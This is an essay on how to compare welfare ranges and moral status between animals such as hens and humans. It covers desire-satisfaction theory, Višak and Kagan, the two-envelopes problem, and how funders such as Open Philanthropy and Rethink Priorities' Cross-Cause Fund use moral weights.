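Under desire-satisfaction theory, the result depends on what one measures. Fischer told the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a project based on this theory would look for signs that some animals have stronger desires, so that frustrating them is worse for the animal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hen has 10 desires with an average strength of 5, and a person has 200 with an average strength of 10. The hen's figure is half the person's if one compares average strength, but one-fortieth if one compares total strength.

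| What determines welfare | Hen's range relative to a human's |
|---|---|
| Proportion of desires satisfied | 1 |
| Average strength of the desires | 0.5 |
| Number of desires | 0.05 |
| Total strength of the desires | 0.025 |

The lower figures are especially uncertain, because it's unclear how to count desires. Someone who wants a career in medicine also wants to pass her exams and to get to tomorrow's lecture, which could count as one desire or three. Giving extra weight to complex desires would widen the gap again, and there is no agreed measure of complexity.

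If Tim's frustrated desire for the pain to stop outweighs all his satisfied desires, a desire theorist might try to use his case to limit how much those satisfied desires can be worth. But how Tim weighs them may depend on when someone asks him. During the torture he might give up his marriage to stop the pain, and a month later he might say the marriage mattered more. As one reader of the post noted, he may undervalue the other goods while he is in pain and underestimate the pain once it is over.

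People also have desires about things beyond their own lives. Someone might accept torture to spare thousands of strangers from it. If satisfying that desire counts towards her own welfare, the human range may have no clear upper end. The reader who raised this possibility found it psychologically suspect, since hardly anything motivates people as strongly as torture does while it lasts. A desire theorist can exclude such desires, but then needs to explain which ones count. Until someone settles these questions, Fischer's tenfold limit doesn't cover desire-satisfaction theory.

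### Theories that make the ranges equal

Some theories remove the gap altogether. Fischer mentions three in his post on animal-friendly results, to show that equal welfare ranges are not obviously absurd. One holds that welfare depends on the proportion of desires satisfied. Another is *perfectionism*, the view that a being does well by flourishing as a member of its kind. If the standard is different for each species, a hen that does everything hens do well is flourishing as fully as any human. Concluding that she has as much welfare takes a further step, because full flourishing could amount to more welfare in one species than in another.

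The third is *variabilism*, the view that different theories of welfare are true of different beings. Hedonism might be true of hens, for example, and an objective list theory of people. Fischer thinks variabilism most naturally leads to equal ranges, but someone who combines it with the list theory could still say that people have additional goods and therefore more welfare at stake. Equal ranges would require a further principle that makes a hen's best state equal to a human's. In the argument about Tim, Fischer assumes instead that the same theory is true of everyone, as a concession to people who expect large differences.

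Višak's *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022) is one of the few sustained defences of equal welfare ranges. She criticises Shelly Kagan's view that people are generally better off than animals because they can have goods such as friendship and achievement. According to Faria's (2024) review, Višak asks why a solitary animal should be worse off than a social one just because it has no relationships. This is a good question for Fischer's list theory too, which assumes that an animal's range is smaller if it can't have one of the goods. A list theorist can reply that the solitary animal isn't deprived of anything but still has less good in its life.

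Višak's own case rests partly on the idea that an animal's welfare is the share of its achievable good that it attains, so that every species has the same maximum of 100 per cent. She argues that animal welfare scientists talk about welfare this way, and that the most plausible non-hedonist theories treat it the same way. Fischer and Timmerman (2024), who also review the book, reply that these scientists want to improve conditions within a species and have no special authority on what welfare is. They also think she misreads the theories, which they take to measure how close an animal is to its own best state but not how good that state is.

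Fischer and Timmerman then describe Elderly Eileen, who has many strong desires, all satisfied except a very faint wish for the Phoenix Suns to win the basketball championship, which they never will in her lifetime. A pill would make her faintly want the Suns to lose and would erase all her other desires. If welfare is the proportion of desires satisfied, the pill would raise hers to 100 per cent, so she ought to take it for her own good, which is hard to believe. They argue that any relative view faces the same problem, because it can always count a life as better after shrinking what the person could achieve. This seems decisive against the simple proportional theory, and it removes one of Fischer's own examples of a theory that makes welfare ranges equal.

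Višak has a separate argument for hedonists. She argues that pleasure and pain evolved to help animals choose between options, which depends on how useful one option is compared with another. She thinks it would make no sense for one species' experiences to range from mildly pleasant to mildly unpleasant while another's ranged from extreme pleasure to extreme pain. Fischer and Timmerman answer that evolution often gives species unequal versions of the same ability. An owl's eyesight and a naked mole rat's faint sense of light and dark both evolved because they were useful, but there is no reason to think they are equally useful.

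This shows that a shared function doesn't guarantee equal ranges, but it gives no reason to expect unequal ones. Timmerman also wrote the chapter on Višak's arguments in Fischer's Oxford volume. In their review, he and Fischer allow that the ranges could be equal. Faria thinks Višak needs to say more about intensity, and cites earlier work in which Jason Schukraft suggests that a richer emotional life may widen the range of feeling, while greater cognitive complexity has mixed effects.

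## Whether equal welfare counts equally across species, and what follows for funding

Suppose a hen's welfare range is a third of a human's. A funder still needs a moral assumption to decide how much her suffering counts. Under unitarianism, equal amounts of welfare count equally whatever the species, so suffering that takes up a given share of the hen's range counts a third as much as suffering that takes up the same share of a person's. Hierarchicalism also weights welfare by *moral status*. If a person's status is 1 and the hen's is 0.1, her suffering counts one-thirtieth as much as the person's.

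### Kagan's case for hierarchy

Shelly Kagan, the Yale philosopher who coined the name "unitarianism", rejects the view. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, he argues that the features that give an individual moral standing come in degrees, and that unless something prevents it, we should expect those who have more of these features to count for more. People have more of them than hens do, so by this argument people count for more.

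A unitarian will reject the second premise. Citizens have to reach a certain age to vote but don't get extra votes as they grow older, and moral status might likewise require a capacity to feel without increasing with it. Kagan therefore also relies on cases. Suppose a mouse has 9 units of welfare out of a possible 10, and a person has 10 out of a possible 100. The mouse is worse off, so an egalitarian who gives both the same status should help the mouse first. Kagan finds that conclusion impossible to take seriously, and giving mice a lower status avoids it. But the case is a weak objection to the Moral Weight Project, which assumes utilitarianism, because utilitarianism gives no priority to whoever is worse off.

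If status rises with capacity, beings with greater capacities than ours would outrank us. Kagan finds this humbling but acceptable. He is more troubled by what the view implies for humans with severe cognitive impairments, whose capacities may be no greater than some animals'. He argues that they have *modal personhood*, meaning they could have been persons. He thinks this gives them a higher status than animals with similar minds, though still a lower one than ours, and he accepts that result.

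Modal personhood needs some limit, however. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that becomes a person by taking a supervitamin, and he would give that dog full human status. But if the vitamin existed, an ordinary retriever could have become a person too. The hierarchicalist can say that this possibility is too remote to count, but then has to explain where the cutoff lies. Favouring our own species avoids that question, but Ariel Simnegar (2023), in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, asks whether we should care a thousand times less about Danes if they turned out to descend from a different hominid.

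Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, which seems to give some of them a slightly higher status than others. Kagan answers that moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and motivation. Nobody can reliably place individuals on a fine scale, so he expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels of status at most, with all ordinary adults on the same level. He suggests, only as an illustration, separate levels for great apes and dolphins; dogs and pigs; rabbits and cows; most birds, fish and reptiles; and insects. He concedes that the same reasoning could in principle lead to a single level for everyone, which would be unitarianism, but he thinks people can manage more than one level.

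This puts a hen two levels below a pig but doesn't specify how much less she counts, so a funder could apply a discount factor of 2 or 1,000. Simnegar asked Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the area, what exact figure it used and how it had derived it. Without a method for setting the discount, hierarchicalists can choose whichever one supports the funding they already prefer. Kagan doesn't use the view this way. He calls our treatment of animals a moral horror and thinks they count for far more than we usually admit.

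### Counting a trait twice

A hierarchicalist can also end up with a large discount by counting one trait twice. Emotional richness and complex decision-making are among the project's proxies, so a hen with less of them already gets a smaller welfare range. On Kagan's view, much the same capacities determine moral status. If they reduce both her welfare range and her status to a third of a person's, her suffering counts a ninth as much as a person's.

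This may be justified, since a trait could both make pain stronger and make it matter more, but each claim needs its own argument. Imagining a hen and a person in equally intense pain for equally long can separate the two claims. A hierarchicalist would still favour the person. Anyone who sees no reason to help the person first was only thinking that hens feel less, which the welfare range already covers.

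### Finding two equal pains

Finding two such pains in practice is harder. Browning, who once worked with two otters called Paddy and Sneezy, imagines giving them crayfish and scoring their reactions, such as vocalisations and changes in heart rate. If Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100, Paddy may enjoy the crayfish twice as much, or she may just show her pleasure more.

More testing doesn't settle whether Paddy enjoys the crayfish more than Sneezy does, because the scores fit either of two assumptions. Suppose that across many situations Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If both otters have the same range of feeling, each is a little over halfway up its own scale, so they enjoy the crayfish about equally. If a given score reflects the same feeling in both, Paddy enjoys hers twice as much.

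Browning thinks similar brains and a shared evolutionary history can justify one assumption or the other, and that agreement between several kinds of measurement helps. This works best within a species, because the same behaviour can mean different things in different species. For example, mice in a new place urinate to mark it with their scent, while rats do so out of fear.

The Moral Weight Project assumed that a trait is about as good a sign of intensity in a hen as in a human, rather than that hens and people have the same range of feeling, which would have made their welfare ranges equal before anyone looked at the evidence. The project's assumption is also hard to check, so even if unitarianism is true, a funder may be unable to tell which amounts of welfare are equal. Hierarchicalists have the same problem, because they need to know how much welfare a hen has before they can discount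 it.

### Whether to blame utilitarianism

Fischer thinks people who dislike the practical results should question utilitarianism before the estimates. Utilitarianism looks only at outcomes, counts only welfare, treats everyone's welfare impartially and adds it up, so the results depend heavily on the number of animals. He expects radical conclusions even if welfare ranges differ a lot. Karnofsky's 2016 figure of 10,000 supports this, since even if a hen's year counted for a hundredth of a person's, campaigns against cages would still do 100 times as much good per dollar as the best health charities.

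Fischer thinks it would be circular to reject the welfare range estimates on the grounds that the case for utilitarianism is stronger. Part of the evidence for utilitarianism is that it fits our intuitions about right and wrong. If it fits them only when animals have tiny welfare ranges, we can't use that fit to show that their ranges are tiny.

That is a good answer to someone who has no other reason to doubt the estimates. It doesn't show that the conclusion depends only on utilitarianism, because the weights and what each charity achieves also matter. If hen campaigns did only 10 times as much good as the health charities with equal weights, a weight of a third for hens would still favour the campaigns, but a weight of a hundredth would favour the health charities by a factor of 10.

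Giving up utilitarianism doesn't automatically favour people either. Kagan points out that a unitarian can be a *deontologist*, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and can hold that harming an innocent animal is wrong in the same way as harming an innocent person. Such a deontologist might object to cages more strongly than a utilitarian does, though whether a donor who keeps no hens has to pay to remove the cages is a separate question. Others might deny that small harms can add up to outweigh a death. But a broken bone is not a small harm, and someone who refuses to add up broken bones would also have to save one person's life rather than spare a million people a broken leg.

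### When several discounts multiply

Simnegar argued in 2023 that Open Philanthropy should move towards spending most of its near-term budget on animals, because cage-free campaigns do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. The figure draws on Rethink Priorities' weights and an analysis by Vasco Grilo. It is an average over past campaigns, and Simnegar acknowledged that the next dollar might do only a tenth as much good.

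Dropping one assumption would rarely close such a gap, but dropping two might. The table combines the factors Fischer allows for goods other than pleasure (3 and 10) with discounts for moral status (10 and 100). The last column repeats the calculation for a hypothetical gap of 10.

| Discount for other goods | Discount for status | Starting gap of 1,000 | Starting gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | 10 |
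| 3 | 10 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

If the campaigns start out 1,000 times as good as the health charities, they are still 33 times as good after the moderate pair of discounts and equally good after the larger pair. If they start out 10 times as good, the health charities come out three times as good as the campaigns after the moderate pair and 100 times as good after the larger pair. Whether the philosophical assumptions matter to a funder therefore depends heavily on how much good the next dollar would do before any discount, which is an empirical question.

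Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on global health and wellbeing, replied under Simnegar's post that Open Philanthropy estimated the gap to be "within one order of magnitude, not three", and that a factor of 10 was within the margin of error. She thought the next animal grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis of past campaigns. Open Philanthropy also used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities, based partly on earlier work by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, and a narrower welfare range than Grilo's. Her estimate already includes these weights, so discounting it again for the doubts behind them would count those doubts twice.

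Oehlsen understood the 1,000 figure to imply that 0.85 years of a chicken's life in better conditions are worth a year of human life. That is more than Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for chickens allows. If welfare ranges are symmetrical, a DALY is worth half the human range, and even moving a hen from her worst possible state to her best for a year would avert only about 0.66 DALYs. If Oehlsen's reading is right, the 1,000 figure depends on hens having a much wider welfare range than the median estimate.

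In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), Nick Laing, who runs a health charity, lists four of the project's choices that favoured animals. He puts no number on one of them, the choice of researchers sympathetic to animals. He thinks assuming hedonism raised the estimates by a factor of 1.5 to 10, and giving neuron counts little weight raised them by 1.5 to 5. He guesses a factor of 2 to 10 for giving a pig that shows anxiety the same credit as an anxious human, whose anxiety may be stronger. Multiplying these factors, he says other choices could have made the estimates 5 to 500 times lower.

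Fischer answered that the choices matter only if they were wrong, and that Laing had given no reason to think they were. Some of the team's choices also lowered the estimates for animals, such as giving them no credit for senses that humans lack, though Laing doubts that these changed the results more than twofold. The top of Laing's range is probably too high, because he allows that giving more weight to neurons might remove the need to discount behaviour. Without the discount for behaviour, the 500 becomes 50. But Laing is right that nobody can dismiss a factor of 10 before knowing the other factors. Fischer had said that even a tenfold effect from the theory of welfare might not matter in practice, but with a starting gap of 10 it plainly would.

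### Neuron counts and the two-envelopes problem

The dispute over neuron counts is partly about what neurons do. Laing likes neuron counts because they are concrete and fit our intuitions about animals. A pig has about 1/200 as many neurons as a human, yet its median estimate is still about half the human value. Fischer grants that more neurons might allow more intense feelings. But they might also make an animal more intelligent, and an intelligent animal may need less pain to learn what to avoid.

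He also told Laing that giving neurons more weight would change little. If a fifth of the weight went to a model in which animals have no welfare range, the average would fall by a fifth. A fivefold drop would need four-fifths of the weight. This is correct given how the project averages, but Carl Shulman, another commenter on Simnegar's post, thinks this method largely determines the result in advance.

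His objection is a version of the *two-envelopes problem*, a puzzle about averaging ratios. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to be worth 1/3 or 1/9 of a human. Fixing the human's value at 1 gives the chicken an average value of 0.22. Fixing the chicken's value at 1 instead gives the human an average value of 6, the mean of 3 and 9, which makes a chicken worth 1/6 of a human, or 0.17. The results differ only because the unit changed, since the beliefs are the same in both calculations.

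The difference here is small, but it grows quickly as the possibilities move further apart. If the lower value is 0.0024, the chicken's share of the human neuron count, fixing the human gives 0.17 and fixing the chicken gives about 0.005. Neither choice is neutral, because fixing the chicken lets the hypotheses least favourable to chickens dominate the average, while fixing the human gives them little influence on it.

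In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Rethink Priorities' Derek Shiller (2024) defends holding the human value fixed. He argues that we know from our own experience how bad a migraine is, and learning more about chickens won't make it better or worse. We don't know how much chickens feel, so their value should vary. He adds that the project assumes hedonism throughout and averages over factual questions about animals' feelings, whereas the best-known version of the objection concerns averaging across different moral theories.

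One reader replied with a case in which a human and an alien each have a friend in danger, and there is time to save only one. Each is unsure how much the other species can feel. If each holds the value of its own species fixed, each can conclude that the other's friend is worth more, although their situations are the same. Shiller agrees that this is odd, but says the two have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience. That explains how they could disagree, but each may still be giving the stranger extra value simply for being hard to understand.

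Even if Shiller is right about feelings, his reasoning doesn't cover uncertainty about the theory of welfare. For related moral theories, he proposes holding fixed whatever they value for the same reasons. Hedonism and an objective list theory can agree about how bad a given pain is, while the list theory adds goods that only people can have. Suppose a chicken is worth 1/3 of a human if hedonism is true, and 1/9 if the list theory is true and triples the human range. If the chicken has only pleasures and pains, Shiller's method holds its value fixed, and a human is worth either 3 or 9 chickens. If the two theories are equally likely, a human is worth 6 chickens on average, so a chicken is worth 0.17 of a human. The project's way of averaging would give 0.22. It therefore suits uncertainty about what chickens feel, but would overstate their value if a funder used it for uncertainty about what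 else matters.

### What funders do with the weights

In 2023, Oehlsen said that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set separate standards for human and animal grants and did not use Rethink Priorities' weights, although it had helped pay for them. She would not commit to publishing its own weights. In the January 2026 newsletter, Klemin reported that Coefficient Giving had renewed its support for GiveWell and committed an additional $175 million for 2026. This fits with separate standards but doesn't show which weights it uses now.

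Laing called for a new, independent study of moral weights in *Is now the time to add to RP's great work?* (2025). Fischer replied that the Moral Weight Project was badly named, because its figures are not moral weights on their own, and that he would like to revise the work but lacked funding. Grilo wrote in the same discussion that, as he understood it, Coefficient Giving and several groups that fund or evaluate animal charities sometimes use the figures to check their decisions.

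In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which splits donations between global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model combines 14 *worldviews*, sets of assumptions that differ in how much weight they give to animals, the future and risk. The model values outcomes in years of human life, so the two-envelopes problem could return when it combines worldviews. One of its nine methods for combining them, Nash bargaining, looks for a compromise that benefits every worldview. This method avoids the problem because rescaling one worldview's scores doesn't change the compromise.

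A reader put the share for animals at 46 per cent. Laing objected that much of the research team had a background in animal advocacy, and Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong. Grilo did so for the fund's online quiz. Apart from ignoring animals, its lowest setting gives a shrimp 0.1 per cent of the human value, which is about 1,000 times the ratio of shrimp neurons to human neurons. Rethink Priorities replied that donors can enter lower weights in the advanced version. On the *Cross-Cause Fund* website, Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from two of the funders whose animal programmes the fund supports. The fund still distributes little compared with Coefficient Giving. Webster writes in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed just over $700,000.
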